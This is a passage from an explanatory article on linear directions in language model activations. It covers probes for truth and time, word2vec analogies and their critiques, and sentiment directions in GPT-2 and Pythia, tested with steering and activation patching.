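# Linear directions for truth, sentiment, space and time in language models

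## What a linear direction is and how researchers test for one

A linear direction is a direction in the space of a language model's internal states along which some property of the text varies. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Its internal states are long lists of numbers that it computes while processing a sentence, and nobody assigned these numbers a meaning in advance. Researchers have reported that a weighted sum of the numbers in a list can track whether a statement is true, whether a film review is favourable, how far north a city lies, when a person died or how large a quantity is.

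If these reports are right, a researcher could find out what a model has computed about a text without asking the model, and could perhaps change that computation. But a weighted sum of several thousand numbers can predict many things for uninteresting reasons, and most of the debate in this field is about how to rule those reasons out. The experiments need access to a model's internals, so most used open-weight models released between 2019 and 2024, whose parameters anyone can download.

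### Tokens, layers and activations

A model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds an update to them. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the update has two parts: an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the rule (leaving out a rescaling step) as

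h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ)),

where h(ℓ) stands for the vectors after layer ℓ and h′(ℓ) for the vectors after that layer's attention step. At any depth, then, a token's vector equals its starting value plus everything the layers have added so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The list of numbers it holds for one token at one layer is an activation. In Llama-2-7B, the smallest model in a family that Meta released in 2023, an activation has 4,096 numbers; in the 70B version it has 8,192.

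A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction is a vector θ in that space. Projecting an activation h on θ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, which gives a single number, θ·h. (Strictly, this is the projection times the length of θ, which changes the scale but not the order of the examples.) Saying that a model has a direction for truth means at least that this number is high for true statements and low for false ones. As Barez and colleagues explain, no operation on the residual stream singles out its individual entries, so a concept can lie along any direction and draw on all 4,096 entries at once.

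The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. Elhage and colleagues popularised the phrase in 2022, and Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 612 papers that had used it by December 2025, up from 16 by the end of 2023. In the strong version, every concept has a direction, so an activation is roughly a weighted sum of concept vectors, h ≈ Σ αᵢφᵢ. Researchers have found counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle. In the weak version, at least some concepts have directions. This is hard to refute, because a failure for one concept in one model doesn't rule out directions for other concepts or in other models. Lee and colleagues consider a claim of linearity testable only when its author specifies the model, the layer, the definition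 of the concept and the dataset. Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis "a useful approximation that holds in some settings". The studies of truth, sentiment, space, time and number each test it in a specific setting.

### Three ways to find a direction

A researcher collects texts with known labels, runs each through the model and saves the activation at one layer and one token, usually the last token of a name or the full stop that ends a statement. The researcher then fits a linear probe, which is a linear classifier or regression that predicts the label from the saved activations, while keeping the model fixed. Belinkov (2021) writes in *Probing Classifiers* that the probe's score depends on the probe, the labelled dataset, the model and the model's training data, so a score means little when reported without them.

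The simplest recipe needs no optimisation. Average the activations of the positive class, average those of the negative class, and subtract:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

This is the difference-in-means direction, θ. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, call the probe built on it a mass-mean probe. After subtracting the overall mean from the activations, they estimate the probability that a statement with centred activation x is true as p(x) = σ(θ·x), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to between 0 and 1. When the test and training items come from the same dataset, they use a corrected version, σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹x), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations around their own class means. The correction gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot within each class, and it makes the probe identical to linear discriminant analysis, a method from 1936.

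Logistic regression uses the same squeezing function but searches for its weights. It models the probability of a positive label as

p(x) = σ(w·x + b)

and picks the weights w and offset b that minimise −Σ [y log p(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(x))], where y is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. The direction is w. It is the direction that best separates the training examples, which can differ from the direction of the concept when a second feature lies at an oblique angle to it.

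Latitudes and dates are continuous, and for these the usual tool is ridge regression. Put the n activations into a matrix A, one per row, and the target values into Y. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, fit

Ŵ = argmin ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY.

The first term penalizes prediction errors, the second penalizes large weights, and the constant λ sets the balance between them. The researchers chose λ by cross-validation, which means testing several values on parts of the training data held out from the fit. The fit yields one direction per target, so a year gives one direction, while latitude and longitude give two.

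### A worked example

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, with two true statements at (3,1) and (3,3) and two false ones at (1,1) and (1,3). The mean of the true statements is (3,2) and the mean of the false ones is (1,2), so the difference-in-means direction is (3,2) − (1,2) = (2,0). The second coordinate of the direction is 0 because that coordinate, which might reflect something like sentence length, takes the same values in both groups.

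To classify a new statement at (2.5, 0), the probe first subtracts (2, 2), the midpoint between the two means, which leaves (0.5, −2). The dot product of this offset with (2, 0) is 0.5 × 2 + (−2) × 0 = 1. This is positive, so the probe labels the statement true, with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73. A statement at (1.5, 0) would score −1 and be labeled false.

Researchers can also use the same vector to change activations. Adding (2,0) to the average activation for false statements, (1,2), gives (3,2), the average for true statements. Researchers can find out whether the model would then treat a false statement as true only by running it with the altered activation and checking the output.

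### How to score a probe

For continuous targets most studies report R², the share of the variance in the target that the probe predicts:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is a true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the mean of the true values. Take three events in 1900, 1950 and 2000, for which a probe predicts 1910, 1950 and 1990. The squared errors add up to 200 and the squared distances from the mean to 5,000, so R² is 0.96. A probe that always guesses the mean scores 0. On new data a bad probe can fall below 0.

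For true/false labels, researchers can use accuracy or AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. If two true statements score 3 and 1 and two false ones score 2 and 0, the true one scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average. A value of 0 means that the probe separates the classes perfectly but scores every false statement above every true one. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a probe can reach 1 on a new dataset while its accuracy is only 50%, if all the new activations fall on one side of its threshold.

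### Four questions

The same four questions apply to every direction that researchers have proposed:

1. Can a probe decode the value on held-out items, meaning items it never saw in training?
2. Does the probe transfer, unchanged, to a dataset of a different kind?
3. Does an intervention along the direction change the model's output as the concept predicts?
4. Does a text baseline, which never sees the activations, do just as well?

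Probes need to be tested on held-out items because a probe with 4,096 weights can generally fit any labels on 4,096 examples perfectly, even random ones. The split between training and test items also has to keep near-duplicates together. Gurnee and Tegmark put all of a creator's songs, films or books on the same side, since a probe could otherwise use the singer's identity to date a song.

A transfer test applies a trained probe to a different dataset with the probe's weights frozen. Marks and Tegmark train a probe on a random 80% of one dataset, then test it on the remaining 20% and on the whole of every other dataset. A probe trained on statements about cities, for example, is also tested on statements about Spanish vocabulary. A related check, the block holdout, keeps an entire group, such as a country or a century, out of training and tests the probe on it. Gurnee and Tegmark explain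 that a model might represent only which country a place belongs to. A latitude probe could then learn each country's average latitude from the labels and score well on held-out cities in those countries, even though the model didn't represent latitude.

An intervention changes an activation h during a model's run and measures the effect on the output. Steering adds a multiple of a direction θ, so that h becomes h + αθ. Ablation removes something, such as the component along a vector v of length 1, so that h becomes h − (v·h)v. In the two-dimensional example, with v = (1,0), ablation sends both the true statement at (3,1) and the false one at (1,1) to (0,1), which makes their activations identical. According to *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), Elazar and colleagues located a property with a linear probe, ablated the direction and measured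 how the model's performance changed. Researchers can also ablate a single neuron or hold it at a fixed value while the model runs.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. Marks and Tegmark gave Llama-2 a prompt that ends with the false claim that Chicago is in Canada and asks for a verdict, TRUE or FALSE. They had already run the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago and stored the activations. They then repeated the Chicago run many times, each time replacing the activation at one token and one layer with its Toronto counterpart, and recorded log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE). A large rise marks a place whose contents affect the verdict. It does not identify a direction, because the patch carries over everything in the activation. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, use a narrower version that copies only the component along one direction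 v:

h becomes h + (v·h_source − v·h)v.

In the two-dimensional example, patching the false statement at (1,1) with the true one at (3,3) gives (3,3), which changes the sentence-length coordinate as well as the truth coordinate. The narrower swap changes only the truth coordinate and gives (3,1).

Raw changes in probability are hard to compare across models, so Marks and Tegmark report a normalized indirect effect. If the average gap P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) is −0.6 for false statements and +0.8 for true ones, and steering raises the gap for false statements to +0.1, then steering has covered 0.7 of a distance of 1.4, an effect of 0.5. A score of 0 means that steering did not change the gap, and 1 means that it raised the gap for false statements to that of true ones. To compare probes fairly, they rescale each probe's direction so that adding it changes the probe's output for the average false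 statement to its output for the average true one.

A text baseline predicts the label from the wording alone, or from static word embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every sentence. Belinkov lists further comparisons, such as always guessing the most common label or probing a randomised copy of the model, and notes that probes can decode a good deal even from random features. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls the baseline's score a floor and credits a model only with any score above it. Control tasks, which give each word a random label, measure how much a probe can memorise.

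### Why decoding settles so little

Suppose that every true statement in a dataset accidentally ends with a full stop and every false one with an exclamation mark. A probe on the last token will classify held-out statements perfectly, because the activation there surely differs between the two marks. But it will do no better than chance on a dataset with ordinary punctuation. Steering along the probe's direction should not change the model's verdict on a statement, because it only makes the model's state more like the one after a full stop. On the original dataset, a one-line program that checks the last character will match the probe exactly, so punctuation explains the probe's whole score.

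Real datasets can also contain surface cues that predict the label, though subtler ones than an exclamation mark. In Marks and Tegmark's dataset of sentences such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", the number words alone determine the answer. Garg trained a classifier on fragments of the wording and predicted the truth labels of these comparisons with an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99, so a probe that scores 0.99 on them provides almost no evidence about the model.

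Even a probe that beats every baseline may point in a direction that the model ignores. As Belinkov puts the problem, researchers train the probe after the model and separately from it, and the model's own task plays no part in that training. Emneby and colleagues work out how this goes wrong in regression. If one takes the axes along which the activations vary independently, the weight that ridge regression gives to each axis is

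w = cov / (var + λ/n),

the covariance of that axis with the target, divided by the variance along the axis plus a constant. Suppose that a target with variance 1 has a real link to a loud axis (variance 4, covariance 1) and, by the luck of a sample of 100, a faint correlation with a quiet one (variance 0.0001, covariance 0.001). Without a penalty the weights are 0.25 and 10, and the probe's direction points almost entirely along the axis that has nothing to do with the target. With λ = 10 they become about 0.24 and 0.01.

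Emneby and colleagues found this effect in Llama-2-7B. They fitted probes for the birth years of 8,000 people, swapped the component along each probe's direction between two people, and checked whether the model's prediction of the birth decade followed. The squared error against the new person's decade was 13.7 for the probe without a penalty, the same as with no intervention. It was 7.1 for the best ridge probe, which indicates partial control, but they chose that probe's penalty strength λ by its effect under intervention, so the result slightly overstates how well the method works. A held-out test would have raised suspicion about the unpenalised probe, since its prediction error rose from 0.05 on training data to 0.38 on new data. It would not have done so in a second experiment, which used a small transformer trained on a three-state random process, for which the right output after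 any intervention can be computed. In that experiment, the unpenalised probe predicted held-out data with about a tenth of the ridge probe's error, but moving activations along its direction had virtually no effect.

There is a similar gap for truth between the features a probe uses and those that influence the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to break down a True/False probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Google, into features. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of many parts that are each more specific. Only about 12% of the features that ranked highest for the probe also ranked highest for influence on behaviour. Ablating these shared features flipped up to 27% of the outputs. Ablating an equal number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%.

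A large enough intervention can move an activation to values that never arise in ordinary text and trigger computations that the model does not normally perform, as Makelov and colleagues described in 2024. Emneby and colleagues guard against this in Llama-2-7B by copying only values that another person's name had produced. Studies that steer a model by adding ever larger multiples of a direction lack this safeguard, so their results are weaker evidence that the model normally uses the direction.

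## Analogies in word embeddings

Before transformers existed, researchers found directions for concepts in static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. They did this by subtracting vectors, the operation behind the difference-in-means probe. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) traces the directions now standard for language models back to that work.

Word2vec, a program that Google researchers released in 2013, learns embeddings from unlabelled text. Its skip-gram method uses each word's vector to predict the words within a few places of it, and training adjusts the vectors to improve those predictions. The other method, continuous bag-of-words (CBOW), averages the vectors of the surrounding words to predict the word in the middle. With either method, two words get similar vectors if they tend to have similar neighbours.

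### King minus man plus woman

The analogy result came slightly earlier, in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013). The paper used word vectors from a different model, a recurrent network trained on 320 million words of broadcast news. Recurrent networks are an older kind of language model that processes a text one word at a time. Pairs of words in the same relation differed by roughly the same vector. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector closest to "queen", excluding the three input words.

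In general, if a is to a* as b is to an unknown word, the answer is the word x whose vector has the highest cosine with b − a + a*:

x = argmax cos(x, b − a + a*), where cos(v, w) = v·w / (‖v‖ ‖w‖).

The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The search usually excludes a, a* and b as answers.

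Suppose each vector had only three numbers, with man at (4,0,0), woman at (4,0,1), king at (4,4,0), queen at (4,3,3) and castle at (0,4,0). The offset from man to woman is (0,0,1), so the search looks for the word whose vector has the highest cosine with king plus this offset, (4,4,1). The cosine is 0.70 for castle, 0.93 for queen and 0.98 for king itself, so the search returns queen only because it excludes king.

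### The original test sets

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig tested the rule on questions about grammar, such as forms of adjectives, nouns and verbs. With their best vectors, which had 1,600 numbers each, the rule was right on 39.6% of the questions. Accuracy ranged from 23.9% on adjectives to 62.2% on verbs. Random guessing would get a small fraction of a percent right. Latent semantic analysis, an older method that compresses a table of word counts, reached at most 16.5% with the same training text.

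*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Chen and colleagues, 2013) introduced a larger test that soon replaced this one. The researchers listed word pairs by hand for 14 relations and joined the pairs into 19,544 questions. Of these, 10,675 are grammatical (walking : walked) and 8,869 are semantic, covering meaning or facts (Athens : Greece, brother : sister). Only an exact match is correct, so a synonym of the right answer counts as wrong. When all three models used 640 numbers per word and the same 320 million words of training text, the recurrent network's vectors scored 9% on the semantic questions and 36% on the grammatical ones, CBOW scored 24% and 64%, and skip-gram scored 55% and 59%. The best skip-gram model, with 1,000 numbers per word and 6 billion words of text, answered 65.6% of all questions correctly.

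The total depends heavily on geography because capitals and their countries make up two of the five semantic categories and 57% of the semantic questions. Given the pair copper and Cu, a skip-gram model inferred Zn for zinc and Au for gold, but "plutonium" instead of U for uranium.

Mikolov and colleagues also averaged the offsets of ten example pairs instead of using one, which raised the accuracy of their best models by about ten percentage points. This average equals the difference between the mean vectors of the pairs' first and second words, so it is a difference-in-means direction. Marks and Tegmark later computed the same kind of direction from statements instead of words.

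### Why word counts can produce parallel offsets

Word2vec never sees an analogy during training, so the parallel offsets must come from the statistics of the text. The simplest explanation uses ratios of co-occurrence probabilities. Let P(i,c) be the probability that words i and c occur near each other, and P(i) the overall probability of word i. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show that embeddings with enough dimensions approximately satisfy

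w_i · w_c ≈ log [P(i,c) / (P(i)P(c))].

The right-hand side is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words. It is positive when they occur together more often than chance would predict. Now take the dot product of the offset from man to king with the vector of any word c. Because P(i,c)/P(i) is the probability of finding c near i, written P(c | i), the factors P(c) cancel and leave

(w_king − w_man) · w_c ≈ log [P(c | king) / P(c | man)].

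The offset from woman to queen gives the same expression with queen and woman in it. Suppose that the two ratios are equal for every word c. Then the two offsets have the same dot product with every word vector in the vocabulary. If the word vectors together span the whole space, only identical offsets can do that, so

w_king − w_man ≈ w_queen − w_woman,

and moving w_woman to the other side gives the analogy.

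With invented numbers, "throne" might make up 0.4% of the words near king and 0.05% of those near man, a ratio of 8. Near queen and woman it might make up 0.32% and 0.04%, again a ratio of 8. "Beard" might be half as common near king as near man, and half as common near queen as near woman, though much rarer near the two female words. The ratios match even though the frequencies differ between the sexes, and the offset depends only on the ratios.

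Pennington and colleagues, who built the GloVe embeddings, conjectured in 2014 that equal ratios explain the analogies. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) develops the conjecture into a formal account of when vector arithmetic should work. A more recent derivation starts one step further back and asks where equal ratios come from. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025), each word has a set of yes-or-no attributes, and the attributes determine which words occur together. With royalty and gender as the attributes, the vectors come out as

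man: 2(1, −√s₁, −√s₂)
woman: 2(1, −√s₁, +√s₂)
king: 2(1, +√s₁, −√s₂)
queen: 2(1, +√s₁, +√s₂),

where s₁ sets how far royalty separates the vectors and s₂ does the same for gender. King − man + woman equals queen exactly. An embedding with only two numbers per word loses the gender coordinate, however. King and queen then share one vector, and the question has two tied answers.

Later authors dispute several of the assumptions behind such derivations, including the assumption that the ratios match for every context word. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, point out that the rock band Queen alone makes the difference between king and queen unlike that between man and woman. The 2025 derivation requires attributes that are only weakly correlated. An explanation by Arora and colleagues (2016) requires word vectors that spread uniformly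 through space, and the 2018 account requires the four words of an analogy to lie in one plane, two conditions that critics consider unrealistic. The link between dot products and PMI is also loose for strongly associated words. For two words that co-occur eight times as often as chance predicts, the PMI is 2.08, while the quantity that Karkada and colleagues derive is 1.56.

*Analogies Explained* (2019) explains why king − man + woman does not exactly equal queen. The explanation depends on how well the pair {man, queen} paraphrases the pair {king, woman}, meaning how similar the words that occur around each pair are. The gap between king − man + woman and queen splits into a paraphrase error and errors from statistical dependence within the pairs. In a plot of real embeddings, the gap is visible but smaller for queen than for other words. The theory therefore explains why queen can be the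 nearest candidate without requiring an exact parallelogram.

### What the analogy test measures

In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Linzen (2016) checked whether a high score on the test means that offsets are consistent. He trained skip-gram vectors on Wikipedia and other web text, then ran the questions from the Google set without excluding the input words. The nearest word to b − a + a* was b in 93% of cases and a* in another 5%, leaving 2% for the rest of the vocabulary. According to Rogers and colleagues, accuracy fell to zero in nine of the categories.

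The rule barring the question's words as answers is defensible, since a person solving an analogy would not repeat one of them either. Linzen grants this, but the rule then accounts for part of the success that readers credit to the geometry. If the offset is small, b − a + a* stays close to b, and the test returns whichever other word is nearest to b. This happens in the three-number example, where queen is already the nearest remaining word to king, with a cosine of 0.85 against 0.71 for castle. Subtracting the offset from king instead of adding it also gives queen.

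To see how often this happens with real vectors, Linzen scored a baseline that ignores a and a* and returns the nearest neighbour of b. It was right for 70% of plurals. Adding the reversed offset to b still found the right plural 45% of the time. Plural questions therefore mostly measure whether "bananas" is close to "banana". The baselines did poorly on superlatives, so success there is better evidence for a consistent offset. The standard method averaged 60% across the categories, a substantial 36 points above the nearest-neighbour baseline.

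He also reversed each question. If Chicago and Illinois differ by a fixed offset, that offset should work from state to city as well as from city to state. Reversing the questions lowered accuracy for American cities and states from 69% to 17%. Some drop is expected there, because many cities share a state and their offsets can't all be equal. But accuracy also fell from 90% to 53% for capitals of well-known countries, which match their countries one to one.

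The choice of relations matters at least as much as the scoring. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, built a harder test, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), with 40 relations, 50 word pairs for each and 99,200 questions. GloVe embeddings that they trained on 5 billion words scored 80.4% on the Google set and 28.5% on BATS, although BATS accepts several answers where more than one is right. They also tested embeddings made by compressing a table of word counts, using a window of three words and 1,000 numbers per word. These averaged 22.1%, with large differences between relations:

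| Relation | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Athens : Greece | 77% |
| Regular plurals | student : students | 71% |
| Binary opposites | up : down | 33% |
| Male and female | actor : actress | 25% |
| Prefix re- | create : recreate | 24% |
| Exact synonyms | sofa : couch | 16% |
| Animals and their young | cat : kitten | 2% |
| Suffix -less | life : lifeless | 0% |

Even the relation that made the method famous, male to female, works for only one question in four here.

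Rogers and colleagues found that analogy accuracy in GloVe and word2vec vectors was highest when the answer lay close to the words in the question, and fell as the distance grew. With GloVe, accuracy was 59% for inflections such as follow : followed, whose vectors lie close together, and 8% for words derived with a prefix or suffix.

A test with "marry" shows that distance cannot explain everything, though. The correct answer was always "remarry", and only the example pair changed. The method found the answer with apply : reapply but failed with nine other pairs. For example, acquire : reacquire gave "fiancée", tell : retell gave "betrothed" and adjust : readjust gave "marrying". The vectors for marry and remarry did not change between trials, so the offsets between the example pairs must differ, even though the prefix re- has a regular meaning.

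An embedding may contain the relevant information even when an analogy fails. Drozd and colleagues (2016) trained a classifier on examples of the target class, such as sister, wife and woman, together with random words, and then looked for a word that was both in the class and similar to king. In Rogers and colleagues' comparison, this method was far more accurate than the offset rule and did just as well when king itself was an allowed answer, though it still did better on nearby targets. For many relations, then, a classifier can separate a class of words, which is all a linear probe needs, even though no single offset leads from each word to its partner.

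### From offsets to concept axes

An offset can also serve as an axis for measuring other words. The offset is the difference between the vectors of two opposite words, and projecting another word's vector onto it gives that word's position on the axis. In the three-number example, woman − man is (0,0,1), and the projection is 0 for king and 3 for queen. This method does not search for a missing word, so it does not need to exclude any words from the answers.

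Bolukbasi and colleagues used this idea to study stereotypes in word2vec vectors trained on Google News. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), they report that the arithmetic that completes king and queen also gives

man − woman ≈ computer programmer − homemaker,

and pairs father and doctor with mother and nurse. They combined the differences of several gendered pairs, she − he among them, into a gender direction. They also projected occupations on the axis from softball to football, two words that do not refer to gender, and found that the occupations at its extremes partly reflected gender bias.

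The analogies turned out to be poor evidence of bias. In *Fair Is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020) argue that the way researchers implemented and used them had exaggerated some biases and perhaps hidden others. The barring rule is an obvious cause. If man is to doctor as woman is to an unknown word, the rule forbids "doctor", so the method has to return some other word whatever the vectors contain. Nissim and colleagues do not doubt that embeddings contain human biases. Their objection also doesn't apply to projections, which give "doctor" a score without having to replace it. But those scores depend on which pair of words defines the axis, and they can change when a noun goes from singular to plural.

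Grand and colleagues (2022) extended the method from gender to ordinary properties such as size and danger. An axis from "small" to "large" should put an elephant further along than a mouse, and an axis from "safe" to "dangerous" should rank animals by how dangerous they are. According to Barenholtz, projections on such antonym directions recover human ratings of size, danger and temperature, and Hollis and colleagues (2017) did the same for valence (how pleasant a word is) and arousal. Ratings are in one respect a better standard than analogies, because the axis has to put a whole list of words in order, and that order comes from people who never saw the vectors.

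All these axes come from data on which words occur near each other, without any network that processes a sentence. A direction for size or pleasantness can therefore arise without a model of the world beyond those associations, so Barenholtz uses static embeddings as a control for claims about places, dates and emotions in language models.

### Vector addition inside transformers

Since every layer of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, a transformer could in principle solve analogies by the word2vec method, with a layer adding the offset. For example, if an MLP added the difference between the vectors for a capital and its country to the activation for Poland, the result would lie near the vector for Warsaw.

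In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) studied models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters, using prompts that demonstrate a relation with an example and then ask for a new case. For naming capital cities, forming past tenses and changing words to upper case, a key part of the computation was a vector that an MLP layer added to the residual stream. The models used this mechanism when they had to recall the answer from training, but not when they could copy it from the prompt. This is stronger evidence than an analogy score because the model performs the addition itself, whereas with word2vec the researcher does the arithmetic after training. The finding covers only a few simple relations, however, and the failures on BATS are a reason not to assume that it extends to others, such as synonymy.

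Work by Karkada and colleagues (2026) suggests why a transformer would have such regular geometry to use. They predicted the arrangement of words for months and years from co-occurrence statistics alone, and their prediction matched both word embeddings and the internal representations of large language models. They also cite earlier studies in which language models learned correlations between pairs of tokens before more complex patterns, so a transformer may build its later computations on much the same statistics that word2vec compresses. However, they compared only the positions of the vectors and did not test whether a layer moves an activation from one word to another by adding an offset.

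## Sentiment

The sentiment of a text is its positive or negative attitude. Static embeddings can place "wonderful" and "dreadful" at opposite ends of an axis, but a text's sentiment also depends on how its words combine. "Not bad" is mild praise, although both words lean negative. Networks that process whole texts can account for such combinations, and researchers can change a value thought to represent sentiment inside them and check whether the sentiment of the output changes accordingly.

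### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon product reviews only to predict the next byte, which is roughly the next character. The network's internal state had 4,096 numbers, or units. The researchers ran labelled texts through the network, fitted a logistic regression to its final states and examined which units contributed most. They found that one unit tracked sentiment by itself.

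A threshold on this one number correctly classified 92.30% of the IMDB film reviews in the test set. A classifier using all 4,096 units reached 92.88%, so one coordinate held almost all the information that a linear classifier could use. A unit is a special case of a direction, with a weight of 1 on a single entry and 0 on all the others. Radford and colleagues suspected that their type of network may tend to align features with single coordinates because its gates multiply the state entry by entry. A transformer's residual stream has no such preferred coordinates.

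A supervised classifier that used only words and short word sequences reached 91.87% on the IMDB reviews, almost matching the sentiment unit, so the unit's accuracy is weak evidence that the network had learned anything beyond wording. The result is still interesting because the network formed this variable without sentiment labels. The researchers needed labels only to find the unit and set the threshold. On 598,000 Yelp reviews, a classifier on the network's whole state scored 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a linear classifier on common word sequences. Radford and colleagues point out that Yelp reviewers care about hospitality and location, which product reviews rarely mention.

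They also fixed the unit at +1 or −1 at every step while the network generated new reviews. It produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!" with +1 and "A waste of time and money." with −1. Some of the negative reviews still contained praise, perhaps because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. This intervention directly tests whether the unit affects the sentiment of the text, but the evidence is a set of sample reviews, with no count of how often it worked.

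### One direction in GPT-2 and Pythia

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues looked for a counterpart of the sentiment unit in transformers. They studied GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) and the Pythia family (EleutherAI, 2023), in sizes from 85 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Most of their experiments start from two toy datasets. The first contains film reviews that follow the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is", where the two missing words are both positive (incredible, enjoyed) or both negative (horrible, hated). The second contains mood stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them, both are invited to a gala, and the model has to predict whether one of them feels excited or nervous.

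The researchers saved the activations at the adjectives of the film reviews and computed a direction from them in five ways:

- the difference in means between positive and negative adjectives;
- the weights of a logistic regression;
- principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the axis along which the activations vary most, without using the labels;
- k-means, which sorts the activations into two clusters, also without labels, and subtracts one cluster's centre from the other's;
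- distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for the direction along which activation patching changes the model's output most.

In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosines between these directions ranged from 0.73 (k-means and DAS) to 0.99 (logistic regression and difference in means). A random direction had a cosine of at most 0.02 with any of them. Tigges and colleagues conclude that the five methods approximate the same direction. This agreement shows that the choice of method matters little, but the direction may not represent sentiment in general, because all five methods used the same adjectives and would all pick up any other property that separates the two lists.

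Tests on other words and texts address this worry. In GPT-2 small, the k-means direction correctly sorted all the held-out adjectives and 83% of the verbs at the embedding, before the first layer. A token's vector there depends only on the token and its position, so the sentiment of individual words is available from embeddings alone. On adverbs in sentences about a traveller, accuracy rose from 50% at the embedding, no better than chance, to 84% halfway through the model. For ordinary text, the researchers asked GPT-4 to label the sentiment of the web-page tokens with the most extreme projections. The labels agreed with the direction for 78% to 89% of the tokens, depending on the method, though the researchers made only a cursory check of GPT-4's labels.

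Negation is better evidence that the model computes sentiment from context, because a static embedding could not reverse a word's sentiment when the word is negated. In "You never fail", the projection at "fail" is negative in the first layers of GPT-2 small and becomes positive later. Across 27 such examples, the projection changed sign between the first and tenth layers in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the method.

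Tigges and colleagues also examined single neurons whose output points along the sentiment direction. One is active on "hesitate" after a negation, as in "I would not hesitate", and another on "but" after "not bad". They traced the "hesitate" neuron backwards and found that two components contribute to its activity. The first is an attention head (one of several parallel parts of an attention step) that attends from "hesitate" to the word before it if that word is "not". The second is a neuron in an earlier layer that is active on negation words. These examples are anecdotal, as the researchers note, but they suggest how a model could correct a word's sentiment step by step as its layers add to the residual stream.

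### Patching along the direction

Tigges and colleagues tested whether the model uses the direction by running the model on pairs of prompts with opposite sentiment and swapping only the component of its activations along the direction. They measured the effect in logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. The logit difference is the score of the positive continuations minus that of the negative ones, and a flip means the swap reversed the sign of this difference.

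They repeated the test on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of one-sentence film reviews with human sentiment labels for every phrase. They used 460 pairs of phrases that Pythia-1.4b already classified correctly, without refitting the directions from the toy reviews. The results for each method's best layer in Pythia-1.4b were:

| Direction | Flips, toy reviews | Flips, Treebank | Change in logit difference, Treebank |
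|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100% | 53.5% | 47.0% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% | 30.8% |
| Difference in means | 81.8% | 17.4% | 27.5% |
| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% | 22.1% |
| PCA | 72.7% | 12.3% | 17.8% |
| Random | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

All five directions affect the output far more than a random one, and the effect carries over from a template to real reviews, though it is much weaker there. The four methods that only describe the activations flip at most about one in six Treebank verdicts. DAS does better, as expected, because it directly optimises the effect of patching, but this could also lead it to a direction that pushes the model into unusual states. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge this risk and treat the simpler methods as a check. The results in every row are also a little too favourable because the best layer was chosen for each.

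The directions transferred best to the Treebank in the middle layers. This counts against the idea that they are just leftovers from the word embeddings, since such leftovers should work best near the input. Increasing the number of DAS dimensions from one to two or three lowered the share of Treebank flips from 53.5% to 49.0% and 39.4%, respectively. But extra dimensions fitted to toy reviews may capture quirks of the template, so this doesn't rule out that real reviews involve further dimensions.

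Steering also worked as expected. The researchers prompted GPT-2 small with a glowing review and added larger and larger negative multiples of the sentiment direction. The completions gradually turned negative and remained fairly coherent, though the test used only one prompt.

### How models summarise a clause at its punctuation

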